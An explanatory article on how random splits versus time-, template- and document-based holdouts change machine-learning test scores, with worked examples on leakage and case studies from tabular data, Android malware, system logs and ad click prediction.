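# Testing machine-learning models on held-out dates, templates and documents instead of random splits

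## What does a random split measure, and why can it give a higher score?

In supervised learning, a machine-learning model learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, with a label, the answer the model should give. Developers want to use the model on cases that nobody has labelled yet, so they score it on examples that played no part in its training. They rarely have a separate set of examples for this, so they divide the data they already have. How they divide it determines what the score measures and can change the score a great deal.

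Developers usually divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the model's size or when to stop training. They use the test set for neither step and report the model's score on it. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, explains that the sets are kept separate because a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on its training examples and fail on anything new. Choosing settings on the test set gradually causes the same problem, since a developer who keeps adjusting the model until the test score peaks has fitted it to the test set by hand. When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They cut the data into, for example, five parts (called folds), train five times with a different part left out each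 time, and average the scores on the parts left out.

A random split assigns individual examples to these sets by chance. Textbooks justify it by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same process and none depends on any other. A weaker condition will do. Examples are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability unchanged:

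P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_π(1), …, z_π(n)) for every reordering π,

where each z is an input together with its label. Exchangeable examples may resemble one another closely. What matters is that the cases the model will meet in use stand in the same relation to the training examples as the randomly chosen test cases do. Where that holds, the random split gives a fair estimate of future performance. Where it fails, the test set represents some other population of cases.

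### One archive, four ways to divide it

For example, a company might have an archive of 10,000 invoices received over seven years. Each invoice has a date, a layout and five passages, each describing something the company bought. The layout comes from the supplier's billing software and hardly changes between invoices from the same supplier. An accountant has labelled each passage as either a running cost or an investment, and the two labels are equally common. The company wants a model to do this labelling from now on.

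The layout is an example of a template, the structure left when the specific values (names, amounts, item descriptions) are removed. A random split of the 50,000 passages might put 40,000 in the training set and 10,000 in the test set, ignoring date, layout and invoice. A holdout is a test set made by keeping a chosen part of the data entirely out of training, and we can make at least three from the archive.

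| Split | What goes into the test set | Future case it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A fifth of the passages, picked by chance | The remaining passages on invoices that an accountant has partly labelled |
| Document-based holdout | Every passage from a fifth of the invoices | A new invoice of a familiar kind |
| Template-based holdout | Every invoice in certain layouts | An invoice from a supplier with an unfamiliar layout |
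| Time-based holdout | Every invoice dated after a chosen day | Next year's invoices |

Document-based and template-based holdouts are both group splits: all examples that share an identifier, here an invoice number or a layout, go into the same set, either training or test. The categories in the table overlap. A time-based holdout also keeps each invoice in one set, because an invoice has only one date, but most of next year's invoices will still use layouts the model has seen. A template-based holdout keeps each layout in one set but mixes years across both.

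Behind each holdout lies a guess about how future cases will differ from the archive. Statisticians call a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produced the test data a distribution shift. They write the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

and ask which part has changed. The inputs may change: a new supplier sends invoices in a new layout, while the right label for any given purchase stays as it was. Label frequencies, p(y), may change: the company builds a warehouse, and investments rise from half of all passages to three quarters. Or the relation between the two may change, as when a new accounting rule turns laptops from investments into running costs, so that the same words now call for the opposite label. A random split spreads all of this evenly over both sides. Its score therefore leaves out whatever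 a shift will cost the model later.

A random split can also give too high a score when nothing in the world changes. The cause is leakage, which means that the model receives information in training that it would not have in the use the test simulates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. The score is usually too high because this relationship is absent from the population the researchers make claims about. Two of the eight types of leakage in their taxonomy concern the split directly. Temporal leakage occurs when the task is to predict the future and the test set contains examples older than the training examples. Non-independence occurs when the training and test sets contain related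 examples, in the extreme case from the same person. Kapoor and Narayanan note that non-independence does no harm if the claim concerns a population with the same dependence structure, so whether a split leaks can depend on the claim it is used to support.

### Each split estimates error on a different population

Let Q stand for a population of cases and L for the penalty when the model f gives a wrong answer. The quantity that a test set estimates is

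R_Q(f) = the average of L(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) from Q.

Each of the four rows of the table uses a different population as Q. They can give four different numbers for the same archive, none of them mistaken, and no split is correct in general. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) therefore advise statisticians that the test data should reflect the new observations to which the model will be applied, and that the training data should represent the whole dataset used to build the final model. For data that fall into clusters, such as members of a household, they recommend a random split when the new cases will come from clusters already in the training data, and a group split when they will come from new clusters. They add that the second situation is much more common in practice, at least when clusters are small.

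*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two analysts who have the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past fraud in the records so that she can follow it up, while Bob wants to block fraud as it happens. Bob needs a time-based holdout because his model will face transactions that come after everything it learned from, and a random split would give too high a score to any model that exploits knowledge of the later period. Alice can use a random split because the transactions she will judge come from the same historical pool as the ones she trains on. This makes them exchangeable, even though they depend on one another just as Bob's do. A time-based holdout would give her too low a score.

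For a random split to work in Alice's case, her labelled transactions must also be a fair sample of the pool. If earlier investigators checked only the transactions that looked suspicious, the unlabelled transactions differ from the labelled ones, and a random split of the labelled ones won't show how well the model does on the rest.

### The arithmetic of copying

To see how large the difference can get, suppose a model has learned nothing about accounting. It identifies which invoice a passage comes from, perhaps by the invoice number, and copies the label of a training passage from the same invoice. If there is no such passage, it guesses.

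Suppose first that all five passages on an invoice share one label, and that each passage goes to the training set with probability 0.8. Pick a test passage. It has four siblings, and the chance that every one of them also missed the training set is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The model therefore finds a sibling with probability 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984. Its expected score on the random split is

0.9984 × 1 + 0.0016 × 0.5 = 0.9992,

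or 99.9%. Of the 10,000 test passages, it has to guess on about 16. On a document-based holdout no test passage has a sibling in training, so the model guesses every time and scores 50%. The score gap, the random-split score minus the holdout score, is almost 50 points, and the model has learned nothing that would help with a new invoice.

Labels within a document seldom agree so perfectly. Let two passages from the same invoice carry the same label 80% of the time. Copying one sibling now gives

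0.9984 × 0.8 + 0.0016 × 0.5 = 0.7995,

about 80%, against 50% on the document-based holdout as before. A slightly cleverer copier would take a vote among all the siblings it finds. If each passage independently carries its invoice's prevailing label with probability 0.887 (which produces the 80% agreement between pairs), voting lifts the random-split score to about 85%. The holdout score still does not move.

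With m passages per document, a share q of passages in training and agreement a between siblings, the copier that takes one sibling scores

[1 − (1 − q)^(m−1)] × a + (1 − q)^(m−1) × ½.

The score given by the formula rises quickly with m. Two passages per document are enough for 90% when labels agree perfectly. With one passage per document, the model has no label to copy, and both splits give 50%.

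Copying can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model ignores invoice numbers, reads the descriptions and gets 85% right on any invoice, old or new. If labels within each invoice always agree, the copier scores 99.9% on the random split but only 50% on the document-based holdout. The copier is the better choice for a company that wants to finish labelling half-labelled invoices, and 99.9% is an accurate forecast of the results it will get. That figure is no use to a company that expects new invoices. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and a random-split score alone doesn't show how much of it came from copying.

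### How much copying happens in real data

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a medical example with four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings. A random split puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test data. Because each person walks at a different speed, a model that uses walking speed can get every case right by recognising the person, which is easy, instead of the disease. When all of a person's recordings are kept out of training, the model gets the slow healthy person and the fast patient wrong and scores about 50%.

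The same researchers measured the effect on 10,299 phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Under random splits it misclassified about 2% of recordings, however many people the data included. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people in the data and 9% with thirty, and it levelled off near 7% once they used thirty folds. Part of the 27% error came from training on only one person, so the gap between 2% and 7% is a better measure of how much the forest gained from training on other recordings of the test subjects.

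Labels in this dataset vary within each person, since everyone both sits and walks, so the forest could not have copied one label per person. Presumably it learned how particular people walk. *Beyond IID* distinguishes label-per-group data, where all items in a group share one label (as in the Parkinson's example), from label-per-sample data, where each item has its own. The calculation for copying labels with perfect agreement describes the label-per-group case, where the danger is easiest to see.

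The size of the gap depends on whether the model can tell which group an example belongs to. Hornung and colleagues simulated clustered data in which each cluster had its own average outcome. When the input features varied freely within clusters, random and grouped cross-validation gave nearly the same error, with a slight difference at ten clusters and none worth noting at fifty. When one feature was held constant inside each cluster, as family income is for a household, random cross-validation gave a considerably smaller error in many settings. A model can use a constant feature to recognize a cluster and apply what it learned about that cluster in training. Without one, it had little means of doing so. The gap also depends on the number of groups. In separate simulations, Saeb and colleagues found that it shrank as the number of subjects rose from 4 to 32, because individual people became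 harder to identify.

On real data, a random split sometimes raises the score only slightly. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of leakage across 2,047 datasets, reports that letting the same advertisement appear in both the training and test data raised AUC by only 0.01 in a click-prediction test. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Clinical and retail data with patient or customer identifiers would probably show a larger gain, but such data were not available for the study.

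Two reviewers of the Saeb paper had reservations about holding out groups as the remedy, which they published alongside a reply in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little argues that people differ so much that removing one person leaves the training data with a different distribution from the test data, even when the recordings as a whole are i.i.d. In his view, the model then underfits, and the group split gives too high an error. Little adds that a group split cannot remove a confound. If every healthy subject in a study is younger than every patient, a model can diagnose by age, even when the researchers hold out whole people.

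The point about confounds holds for every holdout in this field, because a holdout removes one shortcut and leaves the others open. The argument about underfitting is weaker when the model is meant for new patients. The model will then face the mismatch that Little describes, so the estimate should include the resulting error. Saeb and colleagues checked this in their simulation by testing the trained models on ten more subjects kept out of the cross-validation. The error from the group split was close to the error on those subjects, while the random split greatly understated it. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed with them about diagnosis. For prognosis from continuous measurements of one patient, he recommended holding out later measurements instead, and warned that no single scheme suits every problem.

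### The same mechanism with layouts and dates

A model can use an invoice's layout to look up labels, just as it can use the invoice number. Suppose the archive has 50 layouts with 200 invoices in each, and that two passages in the same layout have the same label 90% of the time, because a software vendor mostly sells subscriptions and a machine builder mostly sells machines. If we hold out a random fifth of the invoices, with all their passages, the model can no longer copy a label from another passage in the same invoice. But each test invoice shares its layout with 199 others, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2¹⁹⁹, which is effectively zero. A model that recognises the layout and copies a label from it therefore scores 90% on this document-based holdout, but 50% on an invoice from a new supplier. Only a template-based holdout reveals this drop, which matters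 if the company expects new suppliers.

Dates form less distinct groups, since one period runs into the next. Suppose the company fitted out a warehouse in March 2023 and nearly everything it bought that month was an investment. Under a random split, the training set contains passages from 13 and 15 March when the test passage is from 14 March, so a model that has learned to use the date or the warehouse's delivery address can infer the label from those passages. A model in use has to extrapolate from earlier passages alone. The random split also includes information about later events in the training set. If an accounting rule changed in July 2024, the training set contains passages from after the change, which a model trained before July could not have been trained on.

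A dispute in brain research shows how hard it can be to establish that a model scored well because its training and test data were recorded close together in time. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of leakage, describes an experiment in which volunteers looked at pictures while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers showed all pictures of one class together in a block. Every test recording therefore came from a block that had also supplied many training recordings, and since EEG signals drift slowly, a model could recognise the block instead of the picture. Another team repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order and did not get the high accuracy. The original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that slow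 drift can inflate scores in block designs, but called the main claim against them drastically overstated and said they could reproduce the critics' results only by deliberately contaminating their own data. Both sides therefore accept that drift can raise scores, but how much it raised the original score remains in dispute.

If neighbouring dates carry no information about each other, a model gains nothing by copying from them. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compares random splits with tests that always train on the past and predict what follows. Because these tests have less training data in their early rounds, the paper uses random splits of matching size as a control. On foreign-exchange data the results of the two methods agreed, as expected in a market where yesterday's prices are little help in predicting tomorrow's direction.

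### Where the holdouts fit among tests of generalisation

Researchers who study language models have a wider vocabulary for such tests. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, proposed a taxonomy, known as GenBench, for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It describes each test along five axes:

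- the motivation for the test, which may be practical, cognitive, intrinsic (did the model learn the task as intended?) or a concern with fairness;
- the type of generalisation, which may be compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness to accidental patterns in the training data;
- the type of distribution shift;
- the source of that shift, from naturally different collections of text to wholly generated data;
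- the locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs.

The three holdouts fall into different categories on the second axis. Generalisation over time belongs under domains, as does generalisation from one genre of text to another. Holding out the forms of database queries usually belongs under compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine familiar elements in new ways. Holding out page layouts fits better under domains, or under robustness if the concern is that a model uses the layout as a shortcut. New documents of a familiar kind have no category of their own. Robustness is the closest, since a model that recognises documents relies on an accident of how the data was assembled.

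On the third axis, Hupkes and colleagues use "covariate shift" when only p(x) changes, "label shift" when only p(y | x) changes, and "full shift" when both do. Many statisticians instead use "label shift" for a change in label frequencies, p(y). More investments in a year of building would be a label shift in the statisticians' sense, while a new rule for labelling laptops would be one in the GenBench sense. A time-based holdout can contain both kinds of change.

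The fourth axis uses one formalism for all three holdouts. Every example has a property τ, and a rule f(τ) decides whether the example may enter the training set or the test set. For the archive, τ is the date, the layout or the invoice number. The taxonomy calls the result partitioned natural data when experimenters apply such a rule to a single collection, and calls the shift naturally occurring when they take two collections that already differ, such as newspapers from two decades. Experimenters who partition a collection can choose a rule that matches nothing in practice. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments in 449 papers and found that more than a fifth of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially partitioned or fully generated data. They asked how far the conclusions of such studies could inform practical use.

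### How common leakage is

The best-known count of papers affected by leakage comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected reviews in which researchers had checked published work in their own field. In 2023 they had 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the count as a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same error and most reviewers read the papers without examining the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that it is a vast underestimate. Benchmark datasets also have leakage. *TabReD* (2024) found it in 11 of 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tables,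 and some of it came from unsuitable splits.

The 648 papers cannot be used to estimate how often a random split misleads. The list covers every type of leakage, and some of the papers had no separate test set. Of the 41 reviews, 14 report temporal leakage or non-independence. These include a review of software engineering (temporal leakage in 11 of 58 papers), one of satellite imaging (non-independence in all 17) and one of legal prediction, where 156 of 171 papers had at least one of three problems: temporal leakage, non-independence, and input features that would not be available in real use. The legal review accounts for almost a quarter of the 648 papers. Researchers are also more likely to audit a field where they suspect trouble, so these proportions are weak evidence about fields that nobody has audited.

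A tally of papers also doesn't show how far off the scores were. Finding that out requires redoing the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for civil war prediction. Several papers in that field had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared. The leaks came mostly from using test data to fill in missing values, and in one case from inputs that were proxies for the outcome, so a different split alone would not have removed them.

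## What does a time-based holdout test?

A time-based holdout tests how well a model trained on examples up to some date does on later examples. The result can be hard to interpret, because the later period differs from the earlier one in several ways at once.

### Building the split

The simplest version uses one cutoff date. Examples dated before the cutoff form the training set, and those dated on or after it form the test set. If the invoice archive runs from 2018 to 2024, a cutoff of 1 January 2024 leaves six years for training and one for testing. Developers who need a validation set can take it from the end of the training period. The method needs dates, which many datasets lack. *TabReD* examined 100 tabular datasets. Of these, 53 had no other fault but contained data gathered over time, so a time-based split would have suited them. Only 15 had usable timestamps.

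With rolling cutoffs, the company repeats the test at successive dates. It trains on everything up to the end of 2020 and tests on 2021, then trains on everything up to the end of 2021 and tests on 2022, and so on through 2024. This gives four scores instead of one. The training set can grow at each step, as it would if the company retrained every January on all its invoices, but the later models then benefit from more data. A sliding window of, say, the latest three years keeps the amount of training data roughly constant but leaves out older examples that a deployed model might use.

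The split also needs a gap between the training and test periods when labels arrive late. Suppose the accountant labels invoices three months after they arrive. A model that goes into use on 1 January can learn only from invoices received by the end of September, so the training set should leave out invoices from the last three months before the cutoff. Otherwise the model trains on labels that nobody would have had by then.

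A related problem arises when the label itself depends on later events. Suppose the company wants to predict whether it will dispute an invoice within 90 days. An invoice from 1 December gets its final label around 1 March, so with a cutoff of 1 January its label may record something that happened in February, inside the test period. The remedy is purging, which means removing training examples whose labels overlap the test period. If labels take h days to settle, a training example dated t may stay only if

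t + h < c.

With h = 90, the last usable training invoice dates from 2 October. The company should drop all invoices from the 90-day period, including those it has already disputed. If it kept those and dropped only the undecided ones, the end of the training set would contain only disputed invoices.

Purging comes from finance, where analysts often use a form of cross-validation that trains on data from both sides of the test period. They remove training examples that overlap the test period and add an embargo, which also excludes data just after each test period in case the test period's events still affect that data. With 1,000 observations, a 5% embargo excludes 50. Dividing the data into six blocks and holding out two at a time gives 15 different splits. Purging removes overlapping labels, but the model still trains on data from after the test period, so its score doesn't estimate how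 a model trained today will perform on future data.

Developers also have to apply the cutoff to everything they compute from the data before training, such as a list of known words or the average used to fill in missing values. If they use the whole archive for this, information about the later period reaches the model even though every training example comes from before the cutoff.

### What a later period can bring

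The three kinds of distribution shift affect the score in different ways. New content, such as an unfamiliar supplier, lowers the score only if the model relied on something that has changed. Changed label frequencies can change the score even if the model handles each kind of case as well as before, because many measures depend on how common each label is. A changed relation between inputs and labels, such as one caused by a new accounting rule, is the hardest to handle because the earlier data contain no evidence of it.

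The score gap between a random split and a time-based holdout reflects more than these changes, because a random split also lets the model learn from dates close to the test cases. The later period may also be inherently easier or harder to predict. In *TabReD*'s data on loan defaults, a model's error rate fell over time even as the data drifted further from the training period. The researchers' explanation is that random variation in the outcome can shrink over time, which makes predictions look better. A model trained on data from the later period would have done better still, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that nothing changed. To find out, a developer needs to train a second model on the later period and test it on the same cases as the first. The Wild-Time benchmark includes this control.

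### Tables: the models that gain from nearby dates

Researchers at the technology company Yandex and HSE University built *TabReD* from eight datasets from industrial applications, including house prices, insurance sales, grocery deliveries and weather. They made three time-based splits of each dataset by sliding a window along the record. For comparison, they made three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes, so the amount of training data cannot explain a difference in results between the two kinds of split. They trained each model with 15 random seeds, which set the random parts of training, such as a network's starting weights.

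They compared four models. The first, XGBoost, builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Two were simple neural networks, one of which first converts every number in the table into a longer list of numbers. The fourth, TabR-S, is a neural network that looks up similar rows in the training set and uses their labels to make a prediction.

XGBoost and TabR-S gained most from random splits. XGBoost's lead over the simple networks was smaller on time-based splits in six of the eight datasets. On random splits, TabR-S beat the plainer network at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance purchases, and beat XGBoost at predicting temperature. In *TabReD*'s main comparison, which uses only time-based splits, the same kind of model was slightly worse than the plainer network on cooking times and insurance, and level with XGBoost on temperature. Scores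 also varied more between random seeds on the time-based splits, most visibly for house prices, delivery times and shopping offers.

For a model that looks up similar rows, the most useful row is often one from nearly the same moment. An extreme case is one of the older datasets that *TabReD* criticises, which contains the same Facebook posts recorded at several points in time. The task is to predict how many comments will follow. A random split puts other records of a test post into training, and TabR exploited this for very large gains. *TabReD* suggests that the many noisy and overlapping columns in its own datasets may also trouble such models. That could explain why they do worse on *TabReD* than on older benchmarks, but not why their performance differs between two splits of the same table.

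The ranking changed only modestly. XGBoost still had an average rank of 2.9 among 18 methods on the time-based splits, behind only an ensemble of neural networks at 2.4. A developer who chose XGBoost based on a random split would have chosen well but overestimated its advantage.

### Malware: rules for dating the data

The differences are much larger when someone is trying to evade the model. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined detectors of malicious Android apps, some of which had reported scores of up to 0.99. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

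F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They proposed three rules for a realistic test.

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malicious apps in the test set must match the share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Rule 2 guards against detectors that rely on an app's age. Researchers often collect malicious and harmless apps from different places, and one collection may be older. A detector can then separate the two by the Android version they were written for, without learning what makes an app malicious.

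Rule 3 matters because F1 depends on label frequencies. If 10% of apps are malicious, a detector that catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.71. If 90% are malicious, the same detector has a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.89. One of the published results near 0.99 came from a test set in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested DREBIN, a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions, and MAMADROID, a random forest that uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and replaced MAMADROID with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. For the time-ordered tests, both studies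 trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from all later years. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malicious apps throughout.

| Apps and detector | Ten-fold random cross-validation | Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | All three rules met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016, DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016, MAMADROID | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018, DREBIN | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
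| 2014–2018, DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Random cross-validation gives far higher scores in every row. Malicious apps come in families of close variants. A random split nearly always puts some members of each family into training, but a detector in use keeps encountering new families. Breaking rule 2, which creates a mismatch between periods, has a less regular effect. It raised the scores in the first study, sharply for MAMADROID, but in the larger dataset it pushed DREBIN well below its realistic score.

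Change over time accounts for only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the whole record, while the time-ordered test trains on one year, so the comparison changes the amount of training data as well as its dates, unlike the one in *TabReD*. Even the realistic scores may be somewhat too high, because the labels came from antivirus programs whose verdicts take about a year to stabilise. A detector trained on 1 January 2015 would have had only provisional verdicts for many apps from late 2014, but the first rule covers only the dates of the apps, not when their labels became known.

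Detectors also decline at different speeds, which one F1 score for a two-year test period can't show. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divided the test period into months and summarised the monthly scores by the area under time (AUT). For a score f measured in N successive periods, with f(x_k) the score in period k,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1.

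Area under time (AUT) is the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so the full curve is still worth looking at.

The ranking of the classifiers depended on the test. MAMADROID had the best published score. Under random cross-validation with a realistic share of malware, DREBIN and the neural network that Kan and colleagues later called DeepDrebin performed about equally. When tested in time order over 24 months, the neural network had the highest AUT for F1 at 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MAMADROID. DREBIN did better for the first few months, though, which would matter to anyone who retrains often. On the longer dataset, DREBIN scored higher, at 0.47 to the neural network's 0.36,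 but Kan and colleagues had also cut the features down to the 10,000 most useful, so the extra years may not be the only reason for the change.

Android malware is probably an unfavourable case. Kan and colleagues found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android malware.

### Logs: when a date split is also a template split

Computers log what they do, and engineers train models to find the parts of a log that indicate a fault. A log line such as "Received block 358 of size 67" combines values with a fixed part, "Received block * of size *", which is a template in the same sense as for invoices. New templates keep appearing as programmers change the software.

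Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested five neural-network detectors on logs from three supercomputers. They cut the logs into one-hour sequences. For the random split they shuffled the sequences and trained on 80% of them, and for the time-based one they trained on the first 80% of the log lines. These are the F1 scores on two of the machines, Blue Gene/L (BGL) and Spirit:

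| Detector | BGL, random | BGL, by time | Spirit, random | Spirit, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 | 0.426 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.483 | 0.937 | 0.609 |
| PLELog | 0.949 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.841 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.949 |
| CNN | 0.978 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

On the third machine, Thunderbird, the scores hardly changed, but each of its test sets had only about 40 sequences, with six or eight faults among them.

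DeepLog's score fell on BGL because the model learns from normal logs which template usually comes next, and treats any template it has never seen as a fault. It correctly passed 99% of normal sequences in the random split, but in the time-based split it passed only 44% and raised alarms on the rest. LogRobust and the CNN (a convolutional neural network) learned from labelled examples of both normal and faulty sequences. They also represent a template by the meaning of its words, so a new template that resembles an old one affects them less. But their advantage depends partly on the task. When Le and Zhang cut the BGL logs into 100-line windows instead of one-hour windows, both models scored only 0.81 in time order.

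The fall on Spirit looks similar but has a different cause. DeepLog's precision, recall and false-alarm rate imply that about 80% of the test sequences contained a fault in the random split, against about 41% in the time-based one. Flagging every sequence would score 0.89 on the first split and 0.58 on the second, while DeepLog scored 0.93 and 0.61. DeepLog was therefore barely better than flagging everything on either split, and nearly all of its decline came from the smaller share of faulty sequences in the time-based test set.

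Wijesinghe and Hemmati (2023), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, made the same comparison on a company's own logs, a much smaller and less regular collection than the public ones. The detectors' results also changed there when a time-based split replaced the random one.

In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) divided the BGL log into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, trained on the first 70% and tested on the rest. Of the log's 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appear after the cutoff, and 55.5% of the faulty test windows contain at least one of these new templates. The date split is therefore in large part a template-based holdout as well, and its score combines the effect of unfamiliar templates with that of every other change between the two periods. Under the random split, 88% of the test windows had exactly the same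 template counts as some training window.

Xiao and colleagues scored six detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks faulty windows above normal ones. A random ranking would score about 0.10 here. All six detectors scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on the random split, but between 0.21 and 0.68 on the time-based split. XGBoost given template counts fell from 0.998 to 0.448 because it could not tell new templates apart. XGBoost given word meanings fell from 0.992 to 0.676 but moved into first place, even though 418 of the new templates contained no word it had seen in training. When the researchers built this model's word representation from the whole log, including later templates, its score rose to 0.796. They used no labels from the test period, so the rise shows how much leakage through preprocessing alone can inflate a score.

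Results on a second log, from the file system HDFS, show that repetition can inflate scores even when dates play no part. HDFS sessions have no reliable order in time, so Xiao and colleagues kept all sessions with identical template counts on the same side of the split. Average precision fell from 0.98–1.00 on the random split to 0.62–0.87. The scores also depended heavily on which groups were in the test set.

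Xiao and colleagues then moved the BGL cutoff, testing each time on the next tenth of the log:

| Training data | Share of test windows with a fault | XGBoost, template counts | XGBoost, word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| First 60% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.663 |
| First 70% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| First 80% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.776 |

The version with word meanings does better than the version with counts at three cutoffs and worse at the first. The count version's scores range from 0.33 to 0.90 across cutoffs, but at each cutoff all five random seeds gave the same score to three decimals. Repeating the training with different seeds therefore did not show how much the result depends on the period.

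### Advertising: one cutoff is one observation

In some data, a time-based split has a small effect, which can be positive or negative. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied a log of 40 million advertisements shown on mobile phones over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained three models, a logistic regression and two neural networks, to predict whether a user will click, using five days of data for training and testing on each of the next four days. Liu then moved the five-day window forward by one day and repeated the training and testing. For comparison, Liu trained and tested the same models on a random split of the whole log.

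On the first test day after the first cutoff, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the time-based split for all three models. Results from that day alone would suggest a small, consistent advantage for the random split. On the first test day after the second cutoff, however, the difference was between −0.0009 and +0.0008. Across all four test days of the first cutoff, it ranged from −0.0042 to +0.0157, so on some days the models scored higher on future data than on the random split.

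Training set size may explain part of this. The random split had 4.00 million training rows, compared with 3.34 million at the first cutoff and 3.95 million at the second, where the difference on the first test day disappeared. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the random split's advantage returned on the last two test days after the second cutoff, at 0.009 to 0.019. The test days also differ in click rate and mix of traffic, and some are harder to predict than others. The random test set mixes all ten days, while each time-based test set contains only one.

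The random split was more consistently misleading about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual click rates. Advertisers decide what to bid by multiplying the predicted probability by the value of a click, so they need the probability itself to be accurate. Calibration error was smaller under the random split in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the seed. A test can therefore overstate one measure of quality while barely changing another.

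Calibration did not get worse as the test day moved further from the training data, as Liu had expected it would. For the logistic regression, whose results were stable across seeds, the average error after the first cutoff was 0.0091 on the first day, then 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057. The test day alone did not determine the error either, since on 29 October it was 0.0057 for models from the first cutoff and 0.0073 for models trained one day later.

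A time-based holdout with one cutoff is therefore one observation of how a model performs on later data, however many examples the test set contains. Millions of test rows make the score for that period precise, and repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the score depends on chance. Showing how the model would have performed in another period takes more cutoffs, which help less when their periods overlap. Liu's two training windows share four of their five days, and the two test windows share three of their four. Ten days are too few for two separate tests of this design, since each needs nine.

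### Do some kinds of model age faster?

With enough history, researchers can test every cutoff against every period. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arranged the results in a table they call a temporal drift matrix, in which

M_ij = the performance on period j of a model trained on everything up to the end of period i.

Each cell gives the score of a model whose latest training period is i on test examples from period j. Cells with i = j use examples held out at random from period i, and cells with j > i use examples from later periods. A model's decay is its average score in the i = j cells minus its average score in the j > i cells, with the sign reversed when the score measures error.

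Holzinger and Colletti applied this to three collections. In the first, models classified American school pupils by sex from 37,921 yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of an image, reached almost 93% accuracy on portraits from the period they were trained on and lost about 14 percentage points on later ones. A small network that uses all the pixels but has no built-in information about their arrangement started at 69% and lost 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its training period, such as details of hair and clothing, are the first to become unreliable.

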